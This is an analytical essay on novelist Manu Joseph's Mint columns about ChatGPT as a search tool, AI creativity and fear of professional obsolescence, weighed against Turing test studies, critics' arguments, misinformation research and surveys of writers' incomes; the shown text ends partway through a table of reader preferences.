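# Manu Joseph on ChatGPT, machine writing and human creativity

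## Manu Joseph's work and the background to his columns on AI

Manu Joseph (born 1974) is an Indian novelist, journalist and screenwriter who writes an opinion column for *Mint*, an Indian business newspaper. Two of his columns concern artificial intelligence (AI). In the first two paragraphs of *Who would've thought something could replace Google* (28 April 2025), he praises ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, as a search tool and denies that AI is creative. In the first three paragraphs of *Why one should not be afraid of artificial intelligence* (2 March 2026), he discusses the fear of "professional obsolescence", the prospect that AI will make a person's occupation unnecessary, and says that he does not share it.

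Joseph has worked as a journalist, editor, columnist and screenwriter, and a machine that could write well would compete with him in most of these jobs. The son of a film-maker, he grew up in Chennai and dropped out of college to become a staff writer at the magazine *Society*. He later edited the news magazine *Open*, resigning in January 2014, and wrote columns for the *International New York Times* and the *Hindustan Times*. He also wrote the film *Love Khichdi* (2009) and created *Decoupled*, an English-language comedy series that Netflix released in December 2021.

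### The novels and the book on the poor

Joseph published his first novel, *Serious Men*, in 2010. It won awards from the newspaper *The Hindu* and the American writers' organisation PEN, and Netflix released a film of it in 2020. Its central character, Ayyan Mani, is a Dalit, a member of the castes that Hindu society long treated as untouchable. He works in Mumbai as assistant to a Brahmin astronomer at a scientific institute and lives in a slum with his wife and son. Furious at his place in life, Ayyan spreads the story that his ten-year-old son is a mathematical genius, and the lie grows until he can no longer control it. Read alongside the AI columns, the plot suggests an early interest in faked brilliance and the people who fall for it, though this is an interpretation, and Joseph does not make the link in the opening of either column.

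Two more novels followed, *The Illicit Happiness of Other People* (2012) and *Miss Laila, Armed and Dangerous* (2017). His first work of non-fiction, *Why the Poor Don't Kill Us*, came out in August 2025. In it, Joseph asks why the Indian poor, who live and work so close to the rich, so rarely attack them. Some of his answers are cultural. According to Open's review, he suggests that the disorder of Indian streets makes the poor feel at home because it shows them that the country is poor too. Other answers are blunter, such as the readiness of the police to kill criminals. His main argument is that revolutions are fights between the first and second rungs of the elite, in which the second rung recruits the poor.

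Joseph applies this idea to the campaign against Aadhaar, India's national identity number. The campaigners said they were defending privacy. Joseph instead argues that activists resented billionaires for moving into humanitarian work, which the activists regarded as their own territory, though they would probably deny this motive. He says other people then joined for their own reasons.

### His manner as a columnist

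Reviews of the book are also a fair guide to the columns, because so much of the book began there. Joseph had asked the title question in a 2017 column, according to The Asian Age's *Wit, Wounds And Gated Lives*. In *Why the Poor Don't Kill Us is the essential Manu Joseph* (Scroll.in, November 2025), Devarsi Ghosh called the book essentially a collection of the theories that Joseph has recycled through his essays. One is that the second-best idea in a group is always the best idea.

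Joseph's arguments tend to move quickly from something he has seen to a general law of human behaviour. In a passage that Ghosh quotes, Joseph sits in an Uber beside an eight-lane expressway while the driver relieves himself in the open. Within a few sentences, he concludes that poverty is a distinct line of human behaviour as well as an economic condition. He cites no survey or study. In *No Fools Here* (2025), a review for *India Today*, Palash Krishna Mehrotra praised the prose as "statistics-free" and found the book gripping and rich in anecdote.

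Joseph's use of anecdote suits some claims better than others. A remark about how envy works among equals can persuade a reader who recognises it from life, but anecdotes cannot settle a claim about the causes of thousands of deaths. Joseph has described India's farmer suicides as "a depression story, not an economics story", a line that Himal Southasian's *The sound and fury of Manu Joseph* quotes against him. Sanjeev Ahluwalia raised a similar doubt in *Why the poor don't kill us* (2025), a favourable review in *Business Standard* that lists the view that inequality "cannot be solved" among conclusions that appear exaggerated. Joseph told Reeta Ramamurthy Gupta in a September 2025 interview for Storyboard18 that he does not believe inequality is unnatural or that anyone can solve it.

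Critics disagree about whether Joseph sets out to provoke. *Himal Southasian* calls him a novelist turned provocateur who has lost his way, and notes with some sarcasm that he denies being a contrarian. *Open* considers "provocateur" a lazy label and treats the offence readers take as a by-product of his insights, though he used to edit the magazine.

Ghosh's verdict is the most useful of these, since he has read all the books and does not seem intent on defending or attacking Joseph. He writes that he has "never not been entertained" by a Joseph book. He calls the columns "always anticlimactic" and agrees with a film-maker who told him that Joseph does not know how to end his pieces. He thinks Joseph is at his best when he makes an observation lightly and moves on, and at his worst when he is "pigheaded about proving his Grand Theories". Ghosh also complains that Joseph overrates "tech bros"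 and remains attached to Aadhaar and to Free Basics, Facebook's scheme offering free access to a limited set of websites. If Ghosh is right, Joseph's doubts about AI are unlikely to come from a general dislike of technology.

### What he says about writing

In *Manu Joseph on limits of activism, class mobility, and writing*, a September 2025 interview with Abhinandan Sekhri of the Indian news site Newslaundry, Joseph says that motive and psychology are the hardest things to write about, "because then you are open to interpretation." The difficulty follows from his method of explaining why people act as they do. A writer can point to an event to show what a crowd did, but any reader may prefer a different explanation of why the crowd did it.

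Joseph says that writing "could be personality" and need not be talent. He then allows that talent plays a part, because a writer has something complex in mind and needs a certain ability to express it exactly. Asked why he writes, he says he generally doesn't know. He adds that the only intelligent comment he has read on the subject is that writing is a second shot at life, which he credits to Phoebe Waller-Bridge, the writer and star of the television comedy *Fleabag*. Newslaundry's written account of the conversation does not mention AI. Joseph is talking about human authors, mainly himself, and does not offer his remarks as a test that a machine would fail.

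### How a language model writes

ChatGPT is built on large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the program receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow. Training then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The weights come to capture what PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* calls the statistical patterns of human language. To write a sentence, the model repeats this kind of prediction. After the words "The old man opened the", it might give "door" a probability of 40 per cent, "letter" 5 per cent and "parliament" almost nothing. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer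 text, until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole sentence is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before it. Developers also train models on feedback, which makes replies that score well more likely. This account doesn't settle whether the result can be creative, because it doesn't specify what the model computes before each token is picked.

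People can steer a trained model by prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting adds instructions or examples to the text the model continues, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on chosen texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used both to imitate well-known authors. Their prompt contained 20 excerpts from an author's work, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage to write. For fine-tuning, they bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, describe what happens in each excerpt, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce the original excerpt from its description. They excluded from the training the passages they planned to use in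 the comparison.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, proposed the Turing test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He began with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Later writers often treat that figure as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was a separate forecast. The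 game rewards plausible human behaviour, which need not be impressive. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry.

Language models now pass the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had students and paid online participants hold two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then say which was the person. They compared several systems over 1,023 games of up to five minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators chose it over the real human 73 per cent of the time. With a minimal prompt that only told it to pass as human and gave some background information, the figure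 fell to 36 per cent. For ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, it was 23 per cent. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a repeat of the test in Finnish, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 completed games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

GPT-4.5 had the same weights and knowledge in both conditions, but a change of persona in the prompt doubled its success rate. The interrogators mostly made small talk, and the reason they most often gave for a verdict was the witness's linguistic style. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". A pass shows that a program can seem human in a short conversation, but it is weak evidence about whether it could write a good novel or column.

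## The April 2025 column: a good search tool that cannot create

Joseph opens the column by reporting that he has not googled anything for many weeks because he now uses ChatGPT. A year earlier, he writes, he would have found it unthinkable that anything could replace Google Search, which he calls "peering into a void of stuff". He says no technology has improved his life like this in years. In the same opening, he denies that AI is creative. These two judgements need different evidence, because a reader can check a search answer against its source but cannot check a short story's creativity that way.

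### ChatGPT as a search tool

Joseph's new habit would have surprised some observers when ChatGPT was new. In January 2023, Tristan Greene argued in *ChatGPT will not replace Google Search* that the chatbot could not do what Google's search engine did. He wrote that the idea of it taking over was "like saying podcasts will replace universities". His objection was fair at the time, because ChatGPT answered from what training had stored in its weights and could neither look up yesterday's news nor show the page behind a statement. By the time Joseph wrote, OpenAI had connected it to the live web, so the software could retrieve pages, add their text to the conversation and have the model compose an answer with links.

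Joseph also says more generally that a good search query has to be a conversation. A keyword search works best when the user can guess the words on the page they want, which is hard for someone who only half remembers it. In *Is ChatGPT Really a "Code Red" for Google Search?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, quotes an author friend who had begun using ChatGPT as a "way smarter search engine". The friend wanted references that were hard to specify with keywords, such as a poll in which most Americans felt they constantly had to watch what they said. Because a chatbot keeps earlier messages in the text that the model continues, the friend could reply that the poll was older than the one it suggested, or that it covered only students, without starting again.

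This seems to clash with Joseph's remark that the chatbot's ability to mimic human chat is "just a gimmick". But both can be true if keeping track of a conversation is separate from sounding like a person. A curt program that remembered the previous question would search just as well as a friendly one. Freethink's *Why ChatGPT feels more "intelligent" than Google Search* puts more weight on the friendly manner. It points out that answers arrive as a stream of text, as if someone were typing too eagerly, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users before OpenAI upgraded it to the more capable GPT-4. That is evidence about why chatbots became popular, but it doesn't show that the human manner helps anyone find things. Joseph could accept it and still call the manner a gimmick.

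He has good reason to call the Turing test an "obsolete qualifier" for intelligence. The experiments with GPT-4.5 showed that changing the persona in the prompt can determine whether a model passes. But dismissing the test only removes one argument for machine intelligence, and gives no reason to think that machines can't create.

Joseph says little at the start of the column about accuracy, which was the main worry of other writers. Ted Chiang, an American science-fiction writer, began *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) with a photocopier at a German construction company. A floor plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. The copy was legible, so readers had no sign of the mistake. Chiang compared the photocopier to a chatbot that paraphrases where Google quotes. CJR's *Study Guide Supremacy* (2025), which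 appeared two weeks after Joseph's column, complained that language models learn from journalists' work and then rehash it without following journalistic standards.

Google has moved towards the kind of search that Joseph likes. On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, an American radio programme, discussed a new Google search bar that returns AI-written answers instead of links. Joseph's account is believable as one user's report of what he finds useful, but neither it nor Google's change shows that the answers are more reliable. The same model writes both the search answers and the stories, so if it improvises in fiction, it may sometimes improvise facts too, which is why links that let the user check are important.

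### What "not creative" could mean

The line beneath the headline is an instruction not to pretend that ChatGPT "can be creative in any authentic way". Editors often write such lines, so the word "authentic" may not be Joseph's. It softens the claim by allowing for some inauthentic kind of creativity. Joseph makes no such allowance when he writes that AI "is not creative" and that the people impressed by its creativity are those who are not creative. Its attempts at imagination remind him of "charlatans who wing their way through life".

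Joseph claims that the output is poor, that the process is not creation however good the output may be, and that admirers of the output lack taste or creative ability of their own. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a forger may paint a superb picture without inventing anything, and a sincere poet may write terrible verse. The comparison with charlatans fits the claim about process best, because a successful charlatan performs convincingly without real ability.

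Joseph's comments on human writing support the same view. He told Newslaundry that writing means bringing out a complexity in one's head. By that definition, a program with nothing in mind to bring out would not be writing, though Joseph did not draw this conclusion about AI. There is no sign that he has changed his mind since. The opening of his March 2026 column discusses fear and hype but not creativity.

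### The quality of the prose

Several writers who tried the early chatbots would have agreed with Joseph about the output. The Third Eye's *The Intractable Courtship Between AI Language Models and Writers* recounts how the American writer Ben Lerner gave ChatGPT the premise of a story about a young poet trying to rewrite Wikipedia's version of history, then asked for an ending. It produced seven "perfectly anodyne" paragraphs, and in the last one the poet continues his journey "with a heart full of humility and purpose". The *New York Times* critic Dwight Garner also dismissed the prose in *Death of an Author*, a novella written with ChatGPT and two other AI tools.

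Later output drew a different sort of insult. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a short story by a new model, given prompts such as "metafiction" and "grief", about a woman called Mila who stops visiting an AI. The Spectator's *Can AI replace good fiction?* found enough "surface sheen" in the story to dazzle the unwary, and congratulated the chatbot on reaching "the creative writing graduate stage of sentimentality". The remark is scornful, but it puts the model level with people who have studied how to write fiction.

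In an essay on the failings of AI prose, recommended by Longreads, the British essayist Sam Kriss recalls that early GPT models had a "strange, brilliant, impressively deadpan sense of humor" and would break off midway through a response to generate something entirely different. If Kriss is right, predicting the next token does not by itself make prose dull. The dullness may come partly from later training, in which developers reward replies that people find helpful and agreeable. This is a guess, but it fits the order of events.

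Whether the output is poor therefore depends on the model and the date. Joseph presented his claim as a general truth, but most of the examples that support it come from programs that developers have since replaced.

### Chiang's argument from choices

The claim about process does not go out of date in the same way, and Chiang has made the best-known case for it. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), an essay for *The New Yorker*, he defines art as the result of making a lot of choices. A writer chooses almost every word, so a story of ten thousand words involves roughly ten thousand choices. A hundred-word prompt involves about a hundred, and the program has to fill in the rest. Chiang thinks it can do so by averaging the choices that other writers have made, which gives bland prose, or by mimicking one writer, which gives derivative prose.

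He expects the reply that the prompt contains the important choices and the rest is mere execution, but he argues that the small choices matter just as much. He doubts that anyone could replace every sentence of a thriller with one that means the same thing and still have an equally entertaining book. He says people who offer novelists a great idea in return for half the proceeds make the same mistake, because they treat writing sentences as a nuisance.

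Chiang accepts that a person could make art with AI. The film director Bennett Miller used detailed prompts and repeated revision to generate more than a hundred thousand images with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image program, and kept twenty for an exhibition. Chiang says that a person working with such fine control would deserve to be called an artist, and that someone who entered a hundred thousand words of prompts to produce a novel could perhaps count as its author. But he doubts that AI companies want to sell a product that requires so much input, since the appeal of their programs is that they produce far more than people put in.

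This argument is persuasive about the person at the keyboard but less persuasive about the machine. A language model also selects a token at every step, and it makes more than ten thousand selections to write a story of ten thousand words. "Average" is a loose description of how it selects them, because each selection depends on the particular text so far. Counting choices can't show that the writer's selections are creative and the program's are not.

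Chiang needs a second argument for that, which is that language requires an intention to communicate. ChatGPT can easily produce the words "I am happy to see you", but it is not happy to see anyone, whereas a dog can communicate that happiness without words. On this view, better prose would make no difference, because no text could supply the missing intention. Chiang does not require art to be very original either. An apology matters when the speaker means it, although millions of people have apologised before. His position therefore allows for a machine writing something new that readers love, which Joseph's talk of charlatans seems to rule out.

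Ian Leslie had already made a more hopeful case for the machine in a 2023 essay for The Booker Prizes. He wrote that readers value novelists for a consistent voice, and that a consistent voice is "by definition, replicable to some degree". He imagined an AI winning the Booker Prize in 2040 with a novel that feels original and can't be traced to any single author. Chiang's choice between averaging and mimicry leaves out this possibility, since a program might combine many influences, as human novelists do. But Leslie's novel is imaginary, and he requires only that it *feel* original. Chiang could accept that such a novel is possible and still deny that anyone had communicated anything in it.

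Another defence of process is based on what writing does for the writer. In Scroll in June 2026, the novelist Aishwarya Jha argued that asking whether a chatbot can write as well as a person misses the point, because "the point of writing, after all, is to write." This is a good reason for a person to keep writing, but it is less persuasive to a reader, who receives only the finished text.

### The people who are impressed

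The problem with Joseph's remark about admirers is that no admirer's testimony could count against it. If a reader says that a machine-written story moved her, Joseph can take her praise as a sign that she is not creative, and he can do the same with every other admirer. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reasoned similarly about a prize-winning story that it regarded as at least partly AI-written. It concluded that people and literary institutions are "sufficiently confused about what good writing looks like". They may be confused, but the story's success shows this only if the story was bad, which is the point in dispute.

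Joseph's claim can be tested if creativity is measured by something other than opinions of AI, such as published work, though that is a rough measure. The British novelist Jeanette Winterson, who had been publishing acclaimed fiction for four decades, admired the OpenAI story about Mila. The Spectator did not, and called her an "honorable exception" to the dismay among creative people. Joseph's rule is therefore false as a universal statement, unless by "creative" he means something that such a career does not demonstrate, but he could still be right about a tendency.

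To look for the tendency, researchers would have to assess readers before showing them any machine prose, perhaps by having editors score stories the readers had written or by testing whether the readers could pick the stronger of two human drafts. They would then show the readers human and machine passages without saying which was which. If the readers who preferred the machine passages had scored lower at the start, Joseph would have evidence for his view. If they had scored as well as everyone else, he would be wrong. Without the first assessment, blind comparisons of human and machine prose provide little evidence about his claim.

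Gautam Bhatia, an Indian lawyer and science-fiction writer, has a better way of disagreeing with admirers. In his newsletter, *Words for Worlds*, he responds to readers who say that an AI-written piece spoke to them and that its authorship is irrelevant. He says that if such a piece spoke to him, he would want to know why. He criticises the piece itself, from the *Times of India*, for being too easy in both its style and the emotion it sought. The style reminded him of a stone worn smooth by a river. An admirer can go back to the text to argue with these criticisms, but can't do that with the charge that a piece is uncreative.

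Joseph also seems to assume that creative people can see through the charlatan. The novelist Arundhati Roy is much less confident. In *Apocalypse Now and Then* (2026), she writes that "you can no longer use your instincts" to tell whether a person wrote something, and must use an app. Publishers now have to examine new writers like detectives at a possible crime scene. Roy sees AI as a threat to the relationship between people and language, partly because good readers can be unsure what they are reading. But knowing where a passage came from is a different skill from judging its quality, and a reader may rightly dislike a page without knowing who or what wrote it.

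### A result in mathematics

Joseph's sentence is about AI in general, so it can be tested on more than prose. In May 2025, about two weeks after the column appeared, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to look for better algorithms. The models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the system builds on those that score best. One of its results is a method for multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers. For tables with four rows and four columns, the method taught in schools takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a shortcut that, applied twice, takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers. DeepMind described this as an improvement on the best method previously known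 for that case.

If creativity means producing something new, difficult and valuable, this result is creative, and the general claim that AI "is not creative" is false. The system did not copy Strassen's method, since its own needs one fewer multiplication. ThePrint's narrower claim still holds, because it separates writing from code and mathematics, where it accepts that computation can bring "immense progress". Joseph could narrow his claim in the same way, or argue, as Chiang does, that nothing counts as creation without intention. His remark about admirers does not apply to mathematics, because anyone can check the method by working through the algebra, and its correctness does not depend on whether its admirers are creative.

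## The March 2026 column: why he does not fear being replaced

Joseph's second column on AI is mostly about the people who fear it. He writes that the fear is now so common that admitting to it seems "a matter of decorum". People keep telling him to be scared. He is open to the idea, since he considers fear a reasonable way of surviving life, but he isn't scared and tries to work out why.

He separates fear of the end of the world from fear of professional obsolescence. People used to talk about lethal smart machines, he says, and now say that dumb machines could end the world, through weapons or through havoc in daily life. He has neither fear, and explains why with "a theory about influence". He writes that anything that spreads "so fast and so deep cannot be the truth", because truth moves very slowly through people, who are "excellent conductors of half-truths, lies and delusions". He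 challenges the reader to name a truth from the distant past that spread quickly. He rules out present-day examples because hype can pass for the real thing while it lasts.

The theory is not specific to writing and would apply equally to a rumour about a bank. It does not address what language models can do, what editors will pay for or what readers want. Joseph describes an attitude here and makes no prediction about authors or columnists. He could, for example, expect many writers to lose work and still feel safe himself, as an established novelist with screen credits.

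### True and false news on Twitter

Good evidence supports a weaker claim than Joseph's. In *The spread of true and false news online* (*Science*, 2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral studied stories that circulated on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 and that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. Those organisations agreed on 95 to 98 per cent of verdicts. The researchers traced each story's cascades, which are unbroken chains of retweets from one original tweet. If ten people post the same story independently, it has ten cascades. The data contained about 126,000 cascades, made up of more than 4.5 million tweets by about 3 million people.

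False stories travelled faster and reached more people than true ones. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and rarely reached more than 1,000, while the top 1 per cent of false retweet chains routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Influential accounts did not explain the gap, since the people who spread false news had fewer followers. After allowing for differences between the accounts that posted the stories, Vosoughi and colleagues found that a false story was 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than a true story. Bots spread both kinds at the same rate, so the difference came from people. The researchers suspected that novelty was the reason, because the false stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days and drew more surprised replies.

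One result comes close to Joseph's absolute rule. No true story in the data travelled more than ten retweets from its origin, while false ones reached 19. But news can also spread without long chains. A larger share of true rumours than of false ones had over 1,000 separate cascades, each started by an independent post. News about AI often spreads this way, because thousands of people read the same announcement and post about it themselves.

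The choice of stories also limits the result. Fact-checkers investigate claims that somebody doubts, so they don't check true news such as the score in a World Cup final, which spreads around the world in minutes. Joseph might reply that he meant "deeply true" things, and that a football score isn't deep. That would answer the example, but it would also make the Twitter study less useful to him, since few of the rumours in it were deep either.

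Later research found a less clear link between falsehood and spread. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter*, examined about 2 million tweets on 123 stories to see which stories kept coming back. Ambiguity, meaning a fact-checker's rating between true and false, predicted a story's return better than falsehood did. This somewhat supports Joseph's remark about half-truths. However, even the best statistical model explained less than 7 per cent of the variation between stories, and the study measured how often stories returned, not how fast they spread.

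Kauk and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 17 rumours from the 2012 American presidential campaign. About half of the tweets about true rumours came on a single day, compared with under a fifth for false rumours, which kept resurfacing. This is the reverse of Joseph's picture, though the evidence is thin because only four of the rumours were true. In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumours*, Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) found that the emotional language of posts also helps explain why true and false rumours spread differently.

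### What speed can show

Suppose that falsehood does spread faster. It still doesn't follow that a fast-spreading claim is false. Take 1,000 invented claims, half of them true, and assume that 10 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones spread fast. Then 50 true claims and 100 false ones spread fast, and the chance that a fast-spreading claim is true is

50 / (50 + 100) = 1/3.

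Fast spread lowers the chance that a claim is true from one in two to one in three. That is a reason for more caution, but anyone who dismissed every fast-spreading claim would be wrong a third of the time. The chance also depends on how likely the claim was to be true before it spread. If 900 of the 1,000 claims were true, 90 true claims and 20 false ones would spread fast, so a fast-spreading claim would still be true 82 per cent of the time. Joseph could conclude that such a claim "cannot be the truth" only if no true claims spread fast.

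Joseph ends the passage with a more modest claim, that anything that moves very fast is "suspicious", and the arithmetic supports him. The absolute rule fails on logic alone, because the claim that AI will reduce the number of paid writers and the claim that it won't can both spread quickly, and one of them must be true.

X-rays are one answer to his challenge to name an old truth that spread fast. The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in November 1895 and sent his paper to colleagues on 1 January 1896, with photographs including one of the bones in his wife's hand. A Vienna newspaper ran the story four days later. Within weeks, doctors in several countries were using the rays to look at broken bones. The news spread so fast partly because many physics laboratories already had the necessary vacuum tubes, so sceptics could take their own pictures.

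A false discovery spread through the same profession a few years later. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced "N-rays", and dozens of other scientists soon reported detecting them by eye, from slight changes in the brightness of a faint light. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's darkened laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but the observers went on reporting the rays. No one in 1903 could have known which discovery was real from how quickly each had spread, but a test that did not rely on the observers' expectations settled the question within about a year.

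### A belief about AI and a tool

Joseph's theory is about beliefs, but ChatGPT itself has also spread quickly. According to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*, it had 100 million users within two months of its launch and 900 million weekly users by February 2026, the month before his column. Joseph himself has given up Google for it. A tool is neither true nor false, so he can consistently say that ChatGPT spread because it works and that the fear of replacement spread because people catch fears from each other.

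But using the tool also gives people evidence about the belief. Someone who has asked ChatGPT to draft a press release knows first-hand roughly how good the draft is, much as a physicist with a vacuum tube could check Röntgen's claim. They know much less about whether employers will stop paying people to write press releases, which depends on prices, habits and what customers will accept.

Money is a better reason to be suspicious. Newslaundry's *The hype around AI is a trillion dollar lie* (2026) argues that technology firms promote the possibilities, the media amplifies them, and other companies repeat the language to show that they belong to the future. It also borrows the British writer Richard Susskind's distinction between the advance of a technology and its adoption, which usually takes longer. A financial motive, unlike speed, is something specific that readers can check. But it discredits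 a sales pitch more than a fear, because a company selling AI gains if customers believe that AI can replace staff, while a novelist who expects to lose her income gains nothing by saying so.

Joseph's premise that fear is everywhere is also open to dispute. In his Business Standard column *No fear of the future*, Mihir Sharma (2026) finds "a remarkable complacency" about AI. He argues that steam, electricity and information technology all eventually raised the value of human skills, and that AI will probably affect workers differently. According to the line beneath the headline, those who know AI best fear it most. If this is right, fear of AI is spreading slowly outwards from the experts, which by Joseph's own theory would count in favour of that fear.

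### Whether people expected too much

Joseph speaks of an "AI mania", which suggests that expectations have run ahead of the technology. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most had been too low. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

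Some of the misses were large. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry million-dollar awards, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July.

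Some forecasts did predict faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an extremely fast rise in AI capabilities. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked its figures in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. Todd nevertheless counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

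These results are a problem for the theory, because much of what sounded like hype about AI's abilities in 2025 turned out to be right or too modest. Joseph could reject the example because it comes from the present. But if nobody can tell hype from a real phenomenon while it is happening, he cannot yet know that the talk about AI is a mania.

The evidence on employment supports Joseph better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or economic output by now, and there has been none. AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4 per cent most forecasters had expected but still a small share. The results Todd scores also concern mathematics, programming and revenue, and none measures whether a model can write a good column. National job figures, however, are a poor guide to a small trade, because every novelist in Britain could lose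 half their income without visibly changing the country's employment rate.

### Writers' incomes

In November 2025 the University of Cambridge published a survey of people who write and publish fiction in Britain. ThePrint reports that 51 per cent worried that AI would replace them, 85 per cent expected their earnings to fall, and almost 39 per cent had already lost income from copywriting (writing advertisements and other commercial text). ThePrint says the survey covered 332 authors, but The Independent says it covered 258 published novelists and 74 people from the industry. The Independent adds that romance, thriller and crime writers felt most threatened.

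The reported losses are more informative than the worries because they describe something that has already happened. But they are self-reported, and a client may cut a copywriting budget for reasons unrelated to AI. Novelists with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply. Even if the 258 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, so the survey can't establish that a majority of British novelists expect to be replaced.

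The mention of copywriting suggests how AI can hurt novelists before it can write a good novel. Many novelists live partly on other work, and a client who wants a serviceable product description may not care whether a person wrote it. Even if Joseph is right that machines are not creative, writers can lose the uncreative jobs that pay for their books. Joseph is in a different position because his column carries his name and readers may read it for his opinions.

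Rahul Matthan (2025), a technology lawyer who also writes for *Mint*, reaches a calm conclusion too, but for different reasons. In *Writers Should Stop Worrying and Learn to Love GenAI*, he begins by rejecting the idea that copyright exists to give authors an incentive to write. He argues that most writers can't earn a living from writing, so we should ask what really motivates them. According to the article's subheading, AI will disrupt the distribution of intellectual work but not authors' creativity.

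Matthan may well be right that people will go on writing. Someone who earns almost nothing from poems has little income to lose to a machine. But professional obsolescence is a danger to people who do earn a living from writing, and it is no comfort to them that most writers don't. Matthan's own history of intellectual property also shows that money can matter. In the fifteenth century, Venice wanted foreign artisans to teach their skills to local craftsmen, and it attracted them by promising that nobody else could make their goods there while they stayed.

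The American novelist Lionel Shriver worries about a more personal kind of replacement. Writing about a payment from Anthropic for two-thirds of her life's work, she complains that she is "being bought off, the better to assist in my own replacement". She imagines a teenager asking a chatbot for the first chapter of a novel in her style and getting a plausible version of the book she hasn't started yet. Joseph's theory gives her no reason to worry less, because her worry depends on how well a program can imitate one author, which people can test directly.

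Forecasts for journalists conflict. Index on Censorship quotes a writer named Barrat, who predicts that a basic features writer using AI will at first produce and earn twice as much. He thinks news organisations will later get rid of most writers because readers won't care whether AI wrote an article. The predicted rise in earnings assumes that editors will buy twice as many features at the old price. If they want the same number, half the writers could supply them. The media researcher Tobias Rose-Stockwell replies that there will always be a market for verified information, which requires people.

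Rose-Stockwell's argument applies better to reporters than to columnists, because Joseph mainly offers his readers theories and observations, few of which need a reporter to verify them. Indian newspapers have already begun to experiment with machine writing, and *The Journalist and the Machine* (2026) describes how *The Times of India* let an AI write for it. Joseph's job depends more on whether Barrat's assumption about readers is right. If they want a column by a particular person, a cheaper machine-written one is a poor substitute, however fluent, but if they only want ten minutes of entertainment, Joseph has more reason to worry than his theory suggests.

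## Can readers and judges tell? An experiment, a story prize and a newspaper column

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to a blind test of Joseph's remark that people impressed by AI's creativity are not creative themselves. They asked both people and language models to imitate a well-known author in a passage of up to 450 words, then asked readers to choose between the results.

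### Imitating famous authors

The human imitators were 28 writers aged 25 to 35, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts courses in creative writing. Most had published in literary magazines. They chose whom to imitate from a list of 50 authors that included Virginia Woolf and Sally Rooney, and had no time limit for each passage. Three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, worked from the same written instructions. The fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o imitated the 30 living authors whose books the researchers had bought.

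The same 28 writers then judged the passages, though never their own, alongside 516 college-educated general readers from Britain and the United States. Each judge saw a human passage and a machine passage with the same content, in random order. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the real author's version and chose the passage closer to it. The table shows how often they chose the machine's passage.

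| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Style | 29% | 74% |
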